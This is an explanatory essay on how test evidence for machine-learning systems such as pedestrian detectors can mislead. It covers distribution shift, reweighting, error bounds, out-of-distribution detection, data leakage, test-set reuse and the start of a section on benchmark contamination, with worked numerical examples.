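A model that scored 80% on the old test would therefore be expected to score about 69% on the new one. Each additional point on the old test corresponded to slightly more than one point on the new one, and to 1.69 points on CIFAR-10. Later studies found similar lines on many other datasets, including WILDS, a collection with images from wildlife cameras, satellites and other sources. Researchers call the pattern "accuracy on the line". A team that had measured a dozen earlier detectors both on its test set and on the road could fit such a line and use it to predict a new detector's performance on the road from its test score alone.

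Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line could arise. Suppose that each image has a difficulty $\tau$, which follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that each classifier has a skill $s$. The classifier gets the image right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its accuracy on the whole test set is then

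$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

A second test set has a different $\mu$ and $\sigma$ but the same $s$. If we apply $\Phi^{-1}$ to both accuracies, each becomes a linear function of $s$, and therefore of the other. The derivation assumes that each classifier has a single skill and that one scale of image difficulty applies to every classifier. Recht and colleagues do not present this model as the true explanation, but it suggests where to look for exceptions. A photograph of a cat outdoors may be hard for a classifier that relies on the background and easy for one that relies on the animal.

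In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which one group of images was much more common than another, for example a 90% majority and a 10% minority. They then tested the models on an even mixture. The results lay on a curve instead of a straight line, and the curve bent more when the training data contained a shortcut, such as cats being mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. In some ranges, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority.

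A model's test score can rise while its accuracy in use falls if the test set and the conditions of use contain different mixtures of groups. Suppose that an update raises accuracy on the test set's majority group from 90% to 95% and lowers it on the minority group from 60% to 40%. On a test set with a 90:10 mixture of the two groups, accuracy rises from 87% to 89.5%. If the groups are equally common in use, accuracy there falls from 75% to 67.5%, but a developer who looked only at the test score would release the update.

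Wrong labels in the training data can reverse the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models to recognise buildings and other sites in satellite images, using data arranged so that the region of the world was a misleading cue. With correct labels, models that scored higher on familiar data also scored higher on new data. When they corrupted each label with a probability of one half and trained the models until the models reproduced every label, those that scored higher on familiar data scored lower on new data.

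A network has to use details of the image that are irrelevant to the right answer in order to reproduce a wrong label. Sanyal and colleagues prove that this harms a simple linear classifier when conditions change in a direction that works against it. Each irrelevant feature the classifier uses then pushes its output slightly further the wrong way. The total push from $k$ such features grows in proportion to $k$, while the random variation grows only as $\sqrt{k}$. With enough irrelevant features, the classifier gets almost every example wrong that it used to get right by a limited margin. More training data did not help in their simulations, because a larger set with the same share of wrong labels contains more wrong labels to memorise.

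Corrupting half the labels is drastic, and the relationship remained positive with milder label noise in a second dataset, of coloured handwritten digits. Developers can also partly avoid the problem by stopping training before a model reproduces every label. The relationship remained positive, though weaker, for satellite models trained this way. But label noise of this kind is not unusual. Penquitt reported that 18% of pedestrian labels in KITTI were missing or inaccurate.

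Even where a line exists, finding its slope and position normally takes labelled data from the new conditions. Researchers have tried to do without labels by estimating accuracy from other signals, such as how confident a model is or how often two models agree. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. Most worked well when the new images were artificially corrupted versions of the old ones, but they generally failed when the images differed in natural ways, such as a change of background or camera position.

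Success on one new dataset is also weak evidence of success on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven datasets that other researchers had built for similar tasks. One model scored 96.1% on data like its training data and 86.0% on one new dataset, but 49.7% on another, which is no better than chance. After allowing for how well the models did on familiar data, Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in which new datasets had scores that rose and fell together. They studied only this task and models of up to 32 billion parameters, so larger models may be more consistent.

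A team that can label a random sample of what its cars encounter can estimate the detector's miss rate directly and does not need a line to predict it. Suppose the hypothetical detector's true miss rate on the road is 0.5%. If it misses no more than 12 of 2,000 independently sampled pedestrians, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that it meets its 1% tolerance. The detector has about a four-in-five chance of passing this test, which uses a twentieth as many pedestrians as the original. The sample has to come from supervised drives on the roads where the system will operate. People have to search the images for pedestrians without the detector's help, because a sample of the pedestrians it reported would include none that it missed.

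## Changes in the data after testing: covariate, label and concept shift

A labelled sample from the road shows how well a detector works there at the time of sampling. The result may no longer hold when winter comes, the company starts selling the car in another country, or a supplier changes the camera. Regulation of medical devices has traditionally relied on one validation before sale and periodic checks afterwards, which makes sense only if little changes between checks. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* points to evidence that the performance of AI systems in hospitals drifts. How engineers can respond to a change depends on which part of the data distribution has changed.

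### Three kinds of shift

Let $p(x,y)$ be the probability of input $x$ with right answer $y$ under the test distribution $P$, and $q(x,y)$ the same under the operating distribution $Q$. Either can be split into factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y).$$

The usual definitions, which Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, also use, depend on which factor changes between $p$ and $q$:

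| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $p(x)$: how common each input is | $p(y \mid x)$: the right answer for a given input |
| Label | $p(y)$: how common each answer is | $p(x \mid y)$: what inputs with a given answer look like |
| Concept | $p(y \mid x)$: the right answer for a given input | $p(x)$, in the strict definition |

The kinds of shift in the table overlap. A label shift usually changes $p(y \mid x)$ as well. If a disease becomes rarer, for instance, a patient with an ambiguous X-ray is less likely to have it.

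Authors also use the names differently. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines "individual selection bias" exactly as others define covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues group label and concept shift together as "semantic shifts" and illustrate label shift with the arrival of a new class of object, an example that the formula for label shift doesn't obviously suggest. Checking an author's formula is safer than relying on the name.

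### A worked case of each

Suppose that a pedestrian detector misses 0.2% of people by day and 5% at night, and that 5% of the pedestrians in the test appear at night. Its miss rate in the test is

$$0.95 \times 0.2\% + 0.05 \times 5\% = 0.44\%.$$

A delivery company then buys the cars and drives them mostly in the evening, so that 40% of the pedestrians they meet appear at night. The miss rate rises to 2.12%, having passed the 1% tolerance when night-time pedestrians reached one in six. This is a covariate shift, because the mix of images has changed but the correct label for each image has not. The detector is the same, and the test included night-time images. *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift* (Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou, 2023) points out that the safety score can change even when every input is of a familiar kind.

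For label shift, take a medical test that detects 90% of sick patients (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of healthy ones (its specificity). The table shows what happens among 10,000 patients when the disease becomes rarer:

| | 10% are sick | 1% are sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients detected | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 67% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.95% |

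Accuracy rises slightly because the test does better on healthy patients, who now make up a larger share of patients. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would miss the problem, even as its doctors learned to ignore the alarms. The shift can also go the other way. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on data with few cases of a disease and then used during an outbreak. An alarm is then more likely to be correct, but at the same sensitivity the model misses many more sick patients.

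Recall, like sensitivity, doesn't change under a pure label shift. If a car starts to meet twice as many pedestrians per mile, its recall stays at 99.5%, but it misses twice as many people per mile. Engineers who derived a tolerance from the expected number of pedestrians, as Paterson and colleagues' method does for stop signs, would then have to halve it.

In a concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes. Suppose the labelers of the 40,000 pedestrians did not count people on e-scooters, and a new regulation requires the car to brake for them too. If e-scooter riders make up 2% of the people in the car's path and the detector ignores them all, the miss rate rises from 0.5% to about 2.5% on the day the regulation takes effect. The streets look the same as the day before, so software that monitors only the images cannot detect the change.

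Concept shifts also happen without anyone changing a definition. In *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) compared COVID-19 patients from before and after the Omicron variant arrived, and found that respiratory failure had become less closely associated with being in hospital. A model fitted to the earlier patients would give respiratory failure too much weight for later ones.

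### Reweighting the old test set

After a covariate shift, engineers can sometimes work out the new miss rate from the old test. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the detector errs on input $x$. A covariate shift doesn't alter $r(x)$, so

$$R_Q = \sum_x q(x)\,r(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,r(x).$$

The last expression is an average over the test distribution in which each example has the weight $q(x)/p(x)$. (Engineers use the same weights to correct for oversampling when they sample rare failures on purpose.) In the night-driving case, a test with 40,000 pedestrians has 38,000 by day, of whom the detector misses 76, and 2,000 at night, of whom it misses 100. The weight is $0.60/0.95 = 0.63$ for a daytime pedestrian and $0.40/0.05 = 8$ for a night-time one, which gives

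$$\frac{76 \times 0.63 + 100 \times 8}{40{,}000} = 2.12\%.$$

The estimate required no newly labelled images, but it now depends almost entirely on the 2,000 night-time pedestrians. Even if their outcomes are independent, the estimate's 95% interval runs from about 1.7% to 2.5%.

The method quickly becomes unreliable with fewer night-time examples. If the test had only four, each would have a weight of 4,000, and a single miss among them would add ten percentage points to the estimate. If it had none, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. The daytime images are consistent with a night-time miss rate of either 5% or 100%, and no weighting of them can show which is correct.

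Nobody can write down $p(x)$ or $q(x)$ for photographs, so Cheng and colleagues propose recording how strongly selected neurons in the network respond during operation, without storing the images. They then remove the fewest test examples needed to make the spread of those neurons' responses on the test set nearly match the spread in operation, and recalculate the safety score on the remaining examples. This works only if those neurons reflect whatever has changed. Their first trial used handwritten digits, and they simulated the mismatch by putting too many sevens, eights and nines in the test set, which is a label shift by the definitions above.

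Reweighting can also make an estimate worse if the shift is of another kind. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show this with a model that predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel. In one scenario, customers really did listen less. In another, a fault in the company's database recorded half of them as not listening at all. Both scenarios reduce the recorded activity. Leest and colleagues compared reweighting with optimal transport, which assumes that the records have changed while the customers have not. The table shows how far each estimate was from the model's true F1 score, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines recall with the share of alarms that are true:

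| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was almost exact when the customers had changed, but worse than making no correction when the database was faulty. The fault made active listeners' records look like those of people who had lost interest, so the same record no longer implied the same risk of cancelling. When both changes happened at once, assuming no change was the best of the three assumptions. The same problem arises when a car's camera images become hazier, because the cause may be more fog or a dirty lens. Fog is a real change in conditions, so engineers can reweight for it if the test included enough foggy images, but a dirty lens has to be cleaned.

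### Bounds on the error after a shift

If engineers can't calculate the new error rate, they might still hope to limit it. The simplest limit uses the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any event. A mistake by the detector is an event, so

$$R_Q \le R_P + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

In the night-driving case, the distance is 0.35 because the share of night-time pedestrians rises from 5% to 40%. The upper bound on the miss rate is therefore 35.4%, while the actual rate is 2.12%. This bound is too loose to be useful in a safety case with a tolerance of 1%.

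Tighter bounds treat the inputs and the right answers separately. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, restate one for yes-or-no questions:

$$R_Q \le R_P + d(p,q) + \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}_{p}|f_P - f_Q|,\; \mathbb{E}_{q}|f_P - f_Q|\,\big\}.$$

Here $d(p,q)$ measures the covariate shift, $f_P(x)$ and $f_Q(x)$ are the right answers in the test and in use, and the last term measures the concept shift. Chen and Xia show that this last term is undefined when some inputs occur under only one distribution. If the test never included snow, its data don't determine a right answer for snowy images, so nobody can say whether that answer has changed. They instead pair each test input with similar inputs from operation and compare the answers within each pair. Estimating the differences between these answers requires labelled data from the new conditions,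 and a team that has such data can measure its error rate there directly, so the bound is more useful for explaining a drop in performance than for predicting one.

Without labels from the new conditions, no bound below 100% is possible unless someone makes an assumption. However many unlabelled images a team collects, they are all consistent with a world in which every one of the detector's answers is wrong. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, accept this, but observe that such a world never seems to turn up. They make a milder assumption and derive a bound for a classifier $h$ as follows:

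1. For any second classifier $h'$, let $\Delta(h,h')$ be the share of operating inputs on which the two disagree, minus the share of test inputs on which they disagree.
2. If $h'$ always gave the right answer, disagreeing with it would be the same as making an error, and $R_Q$ would equal $R_P + \Delta(h,h')$ exactly.
3. Nobody has such a classifier. The team instead trains a simple one, the critic, to agree with $h$ on the test data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new, unlabelled data.
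4. The team assumes that the truth is no more hostile to $h$ than this critic. Then $R_Q$ is at most $R_P + \Delta(h,h')$, plus an allowance for chance.

Rosenfeld and Garg tried this on 11 collections of images, including satellite and medical pictures. Four earlier methods, which estimate accuracy from unlabelled data, came within 7 to 11 percentage points of the truth on average, but were usually too optimistic. They predicted an error at least as high as the true one in only 12% to 30% of cases. The new bound held in 99% of cases, or in all of them in a more cautious version. The price was an average distance from the true error of 15 points, or 28 for the cautious version. (These figures leave out models trained to hide the difference between old and new data, for which the assumption is less plausible and the less cautious version held in only 75% of cases.)

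This might warn a team that a model is about to fail badly, but it can't establish a miss rate of 1%, because the allowance for chance is too large. With 40,000 labelled test examples and 99% confidence, that allowance alone is 1.5 percentage points, even if the team has unlimited unlabelled data from the road.

### Which kind of shift does the damage

Most research on distribution shift concerns covariate shift. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) checked whether this emphasis matches practice. They assembled 172 pairs of naturally differing distributions from eight tabular datasets (data in rows and columns, such as census or medical records). Concept shift was the most common kind. Training methods designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones.

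The likely reason is that tables omit relevant variables. Suppose that a hospital's records don't show who is vaccinated, and that among patients with identical records the risk of severe illness is 20% for the unvaccinated and 4% for the vaccinated. When the vaccinated share of these patients rises from a quarter to three quarters, their average risk, and so the correct prediction for their record, falls from 16% to 8%, even though the risk within each group hasn't changed. Many concept shifts are probably covariate shifts in an unrecorded variable.

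A photograph of a pedestrian leaves out less of the information needed to label it than a row of tabular data does. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), covariate shift prevails in computer vision because people label different images consistently. New lighting, places and cameras are therefore probably the main concern for a pedestrian detector. A component that predicts whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road may be closer to the tabular case, because the answer depends partly on local habits that the image does not show.

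Tabular data don't always follow the pattern either. In credit scoring, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) cites work identifying changes in the borrower population as a key driver of model decay. The framework tests for such changes first. It attributes only the decay they don't explain to the model itself, and interprets this remainder as concept drift.

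Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, found both kinds at once in two case studies. They split the change in average error into a covariate part and an "outcome" part, their name for concept shift. If $r_P(x)$ and $r_Q(x)$ are the error rates on input $x$ in the old and new settings, then

$$R_Q - R_P = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[r_P] - \mathbb{E}_p[r_P]}_{\text{covariate}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[r_Q - r_P]}_{\text{concept}}.$$

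One of their models predicted which patients would have to return to hospital after discharge. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average when it was applied at a hospital that serves mainly poorer patients instead of an academic hospital. Both kinds of shift seemed to contribute, and both seemed to involve the recorded number of emergency visits. The two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After Singh and colleagues corrected the extraction, they no longer found a significant drop in accuracy from covariate shift in any large group of patients.

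### Losses that the average hides

Accuracy at the new hospital fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% for a group that made up 42% of its patients. In Singh and colleagues' other case, a model that predicted who had public health insurance was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. Its accuracy fell by 13.7% on average and by 19.4% for about half the population.

Retraining can affect groups just as unevenly. When Singh and colleagues retrained the insurance model for everyone, its overall AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.73. In one group, however, the AUC was only 0.42, apparently worse than guessing, though the group was small and the estimate uncertain. When they updated the model only for the people and variables that had caused the problem, the AUC was 0.75 overall and 0.66 in the same group.

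After a shift, a model can fail one group badly and still meet its overall target, like the detector that never saw people pushing bicycles. Hospitals often wouldn't notice such a change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) reports that clinicians commonly check deployed models sporadically, by hand, and using averages.

Checking a model more often requires correct answers to compare with its outputs, and these often arrive late. Leest and colleagues give the example of loans, where a borrower may default months after the decision to lend. A car's computer receives no signal when it has failed to detect someone. Engineers therefore tend to monitor the inputs instead, although Leest and colleagues report that alarms about changing inputs correlate only weakly with losses in performance.

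### Detecting unfamiliar inputs during operation

Defenders of test evidence reply that a car does not have to cope with every condition if it can detect the unfamiliar ones and slow down, stop or hand over to the driver. Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to make this possible. They score how unlike the training data each input seems and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. SMIRK's detector is a second network that learned to reconstruct familiar images and reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly.

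Hodge and colleagues distinguish inputs outside the operational design domain from inputs inside it that the model never learned. For a European car that reads traffic signs, a Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign with only a handful of training images is inside it, but the car may read that sign no better than the Chinese one. A rule based on location would keep the car out of China, but the car could still encounter the rare sign, so engineers need another way to detect it.

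Most detectors rely on the network they are supposed to protect. Some measure how far an input's features (the network's internal description of it) lie from those of the training data. Others raise an alarm when the network is unsure which class to choose. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither this distance nor this uncertainty shows whether an input comes from a new distribution.

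In one experiment, a network trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart was shown dogs. Its training task did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats, so its representations of the two were similar. A detector based on feature distance had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Detectors based on uncertainty wrongly flag familiar but ambiguous images, and they miss unfamiliar images that the network confidently assigns to a known class. Larger models, ensembles and training on examples of unfamiliar images did not remove these problems.

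Li and colleagues also let a detector use the features that best separated the familiar images from a particular set of new ones. Its AUC rose by more than ten points on average, but the best features for one set of new images made detection worse on others. Engineers couldn't choose features this way in practice because they don't know in advance what the new images will be. This also limits what they can conclude from a detector's test score, which depends on the new images chosen for the test.

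These detectors achieve reasonable results on some benchmarks, and they should work best when an input differs in ways the network had to learn about for its own task. But they check images one at a time, so they won't detect the increase in night driving, because each night-time image is familiar. To detect the increase, engineers have to compare whole distributions over days or weeks, as Cheng and colleagues do. Neither approach can detect the new rule about e-scooters.

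False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. If a camera takes ten images a second and 1% of the familiar ones are wrongly flagged, the detector will raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Hodge and colleagues therefore want safety requirements to specify what share of strange inputs the detector must catch and what share of familiar ones it may flag, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

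With such figures, engineers can calculate how much a detector supports a safety case. Suppose that 1% of pedestrians appear in falling snow, where the pedestrian detector misses half of them. This adds about half a percentage point to the miss rate. If a snow detector detects the snow in 90% of these cases and the car then stops safely, the increase falls to 0.05 points. The calculation assumes that the snow detector fails no more often when the pedestrian detector also fails. That is doubtful if both use the same features, which is a reason to prefer what Hodge and colleagues call a wrapper, a separate model outside the main one.

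A team can also test the claim that a car recognises snow. By the rule of $3/p$, about 300 independent drives in snow without a missed alarm would show with 95% confidence that the detector fails on fewer than 1% of such drives. The claim that the car recognises anything unfamiliar can't be tested this way, because nobody can draw a random sample of everything the designers failed to foresee. *Explanation Shift* (2023) cites several theorems showing that detecting out-of-distribution data is impossible in general.

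Monitoring can also show when old test results are out of date. If the log shows that the share of night driving has passed one in six, the test score of 0.44% no longer supports the safety case, and the team can reweight the test or restrict the cars to daytime. There is little experience with monitoring so far, at least in medicine, where *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* finds only a few reports on monitoring systems in operation.

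To check for concept shift, the team needs new labels. Every few months, it could repeat its check of 2,000 randomly sampled pedestrians, have people label them under the rules in force at the time, and calculate the miss rate for each group. Small groups such as wheelchair users would need larger samples of their own.

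## Whether the test data are independent of the training data

A test set can match the road in every respect and still give a misleading score if the detector has, in effect, already trained on it. Machine-learning engineers call this leakage: information reaches a model during development that it will not have in use. Test data can lose their independence in four main ways:

- Duplicates: the same photograph, or a slightly altered copy, is in both the training and test sets.
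- Shared sources: the two sets contain different pictures of the same patient, or neighbouring frames from the same drive.
- Inputs that give away the answer: the model receives information that nobody will have when it has to make a real prediction.
- Repeated use: developers choose between models by their scores on the test set.

### Copies of test images in the training set

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched for duplicates in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular benchmarks with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images each. They used a neural network to find the most similar training image for every test image, and one person then inspected the closest pairs. In CIFAR-100, 891 test images had a duplicate in the training set and another 104 had one within the test set, together about 10% of the test images. In CIFAR-10 the figures were 286 and 39, or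 3.3%. Most pairs came from the same photograph, with the colours changed or the picture shifted slightly.

One network, ResNet-110, misclassified 26.1% of the whole CIFAR-100 test set but only 2.9% of the test images with duplicates in the training set. When Barz and Denzler replaced all the duplicated test images with new ones, the average error of six networks rose by 2.73 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 0.41 on CIFAR-10. The networks' ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 only two networks swapped places, which had been 0.01 points apart.

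A simple formula shows when duplicates matter. If a share $d$ of the test items have copies in the training set, and the model scores $a_{\text{dup}}$ on those and $a_{\text{new}}$ on the rest, the test score exceeds $a_{\text{new}}$ by

$$d\,(a_{\text{dup}} - a_{\text{new}}).$$

A few duplicates between the training and test data barely raise the score of a model that is already accurate. If a detector finds 97% of new pedestrians, having copies of 4% of the test images in the training data can raise its measured recall by at most 0.12 percentage points. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) likewise found that near-duplicates barely affected the results of a large image model. However, randomly splitting a video's frames between the training and test sets creates near copies of far more than 4% of the test images.

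### Frames from the same drive

Suppose that engineers record video on many drives and send each frame at random either to the training set, with a probability of 80%, or to the test set. A test frame has no immediate neighbour in the training set only if the frames just before and after it both went into the test set. The probability of that is $0.2 \times 0.2$, or 4%. The other 96% of test frames have a near copy in the training set, taken a tenth of a second earlier or later. Suppose also that the detector finds 99.6% of the pedestrians in those frames, partly because it has memorised the person and the street, but only 97% of the others. Its measured recall is

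$$0.96 \times 99.6\% + 0.04 \times 97\% = 99.5\%.$$

The invented detector scores 99.5% on a random split. If the engineers instead put each drive entirely in either the training set or the test set, which is called a grouped split, they measure 97%. The true miss rate on new drives is 3%, six times what the random split suggested and three times the 1% tolerance.

The University of York's assurance guidance requires test data to be disjoint from the learning data. Engineers need a stricter rule, because two neighbouring frames are disjoint as long as neither is a copy of the other. Patel and Jung (2026) report in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, lists nearly identical frames in the training and test data as a lack of independence.

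Carmakers do make this mistake. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at one company. All six who prepared data or built and tested models had come across leakage at some point. One had pooled the images from several vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Another became suspicious because a model did unexpectedly well in situations for which it had little training data. Those who had come across the problem in industry said they caught it in early trials, long before production. The two system designers and two verification engineers had not come across it in their own work, and tended to see it as a question of whether the data covered every scenario. Interviews with ten people at one company can't show how common leakage is, but a safety case could go wrong if its reviewers don't ask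 how the developers split the data.

Medical data have the same problem when several images come from one patient. *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* reports on networks that learned to recognise Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease from slices of brain scans. Splitting the data by slice instead of by patient raised their measured accuracy by 25 to 55%, in some cases from barely above chance to about 99%. When the diagnoses were replaced with random labels, networks tested with a split by slice still scored 95%, because they could recognise a patient from other slices and recall that patient's label. With a split by patient, they scored the 50% expected by chance.

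Splits that can put data from the same patient in both the training and test sets remain common. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental studies, found that only four of 16 publications confirmed that they had split their data by patient. According to *MalariaNet*, researchers usually split a benchmark of 27,558 blood cells by cell, although the cells come from only about 200 patient slides and every filename identifies the slide.

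How the data should be grouped before they are split depends on what the model could memorise. In nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, each sequence belongs to only one set. This keeps a parked car from appearing in the same position in both the training and test sets, so the split is a reasonable test of car detection. Other researchers used the same split for models that draw a map of the road ahead from camera images. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found that 86% of the test samples were within five metres of a training sample, because the cars had driven the same streets repeatedly. A model could therefore recognise a building and recall the map that went with it. The paper also found that some methods lost more than 45 points of average precision when the data were split by place instead. Cityscapes, another driving dataset, avoids this overlap by assigning each city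 to a single set, as *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes.

Engineers who don't know where their images came from can group them by similarity before splitting them. Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, did this for drone video and report 98.5% less leakage than with a random split. Engineers can also check an existing split by adding leakage on purpose. In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024), moving 10 to 20% of the test data into training raised the score greatly if the original split was clean, but by at most 5% if it already leaked.

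A grouped split often leaves few independent units to test on. Patel and Jung checked 240 times whether a car detector kept its false detections within a given limit. They got a definite answer 168 times when they treated each frame as independent, but only five times when they treated each recorded sequence as independent.

### Inputs that give away the answer

Splitting the data by drive or patient doesn't help if the inputs contain the answer. Suppose a component is meant to predict whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road, but its developers let the video clips run until just after the step begins. The component can then score well by detecting a foot already off the kerb, whereas on the road it has to predict the step before it begins. The test score won't reveal this problem, because the test clips have the same fault as the training clips.

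Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, give the example of a model that predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients took drugs for it. They also warn against testing a forecasting model on events that predate some of its training data, since a model in use never has data from the future.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined studies that predict civil wars, in which complex machine-learning models seemed far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Every study that claimed this had leakage. In one, the researchers filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so information about the test outcomes entered the training data. In another, the inputs included stand-ins for the outcome. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better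 than logistic regression. Readers could not have found any of the errors from the papers alone, and correcting them required the original code and data.

Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reviews that had found such errors in other sciences. The journal version of their survey (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) lists 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, their list on Princeton University's website had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, including 156 of the 171 papers in a review of legal prediction. The list shows that the problem is widespread, but it can't be used to estimate the share of all research affected, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that reported errors. They also define leakage broadly enough to include unrepresentative test sets. They propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet", arguing point by point that their result doesn't depend on leakage,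 much as engineers argue in a safety case that a system is safe.

### Choosing between models by their test scores

Even a perfectly separated test set becomes less trustworthy when developers use it to choose a model, because the model with the best score is partly the luckiest one. If developers fix $k$ models in advance and test each on $n$ independent items, Hoeffding's inequality limits the effect. For one model, the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For $k$ models, the probability that any of them is so far off is at most $k$ times as large. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

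$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 items and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), testing 1,000 models instead of one widens the margin by only about two thirds, from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points.

A margin of that size can still matter near a threshold. Suppose a team tries 1,000 pedestrian detectors on a test with 40,000 pedestrians. Each detector has a true miss rate of 1.1%, and their errors are unrelated. The lowest measured miss rate would typically be about 0.93%, and the team would wrongly conclude that this detector met the 1% tolerance.

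The formula assumes that nobody designs a model after seeing the scores of earlier ones, but *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points out that developers who work adaptively do this. Each score reveals a little about the test answers, and a developer can combine information from many scores. For example, a developer might submit 1,000 sets of random answers to a test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The best set would score about 51.6% by luck, well within the margin. But the developer can also reverse every set that scored below 50%, then take the majority answer to each question across all 1,000 sets. The combined answers would score about 60% on this test but 50% on new questions, because they are still random guesses.

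To cover this case, $k$ must be the number of all models that the developer might have built in response to the scores. If the developer decides a thousand times whether to keep or reverse a set, there are $2^{1000}$ possible combinations, and the margin grows to 19 points. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) therefore recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

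### How much harm reuse has done in practice

Ordinary developers seem to do much less damage than this example suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) covers 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. Kaggle splits each test set in two. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the competition and can adapt to them, but they see their scores on the private part only at the end. If competitors had overfitted to the public part, their private scores should have been clearly worse than their public ones.

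In most competitions the two scores agreed closely. Even among the best submissions, any effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions usually had very small test sets, or test sets whose parts differed systematically. In one exception, the test data were brain recordings from seven people, and the organisers had divided the recordings by person. These results agree with those from the rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests, where Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop in accuracy to a change in the data.

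*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers one explanation for why reusing a test set can cause less overfitting than expected. Models built for the same task tend to make the same mistakes, so testing a thousand of them creates far fewer chances of a high score by luck than testing a thousand unrelated models.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and chose the settings for each type of network by its score on either a validation set or the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on a small language task. When they chose every network's settings on the test set, the ranking of the networks stayed the same on three of five benchmarks, and on the other two a single pair of nearly equal networks swapped places. But they picked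 the settings to try at random, so earlier scores never influenced later attempts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a developer who uses earlier test scores to decide what to try next.

Reusing a test set is therefore a minor problem for researchers who want to know which model is better. It matters more for a safety case, which depends on the absolute score. An error of half a percentage point would double the hypothetical detector's miss rate. The team can avoid the problem by choosing its detector on the validation set and using the test set only once.

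### Contamination of language-model benchmarks

Developers train large language models on much of the public internet, which includes many benchmarks and discussions of their answers. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. It is harder to rule out than duplicates in CIFAR because the training data are vast and outsiders usually can't search them.

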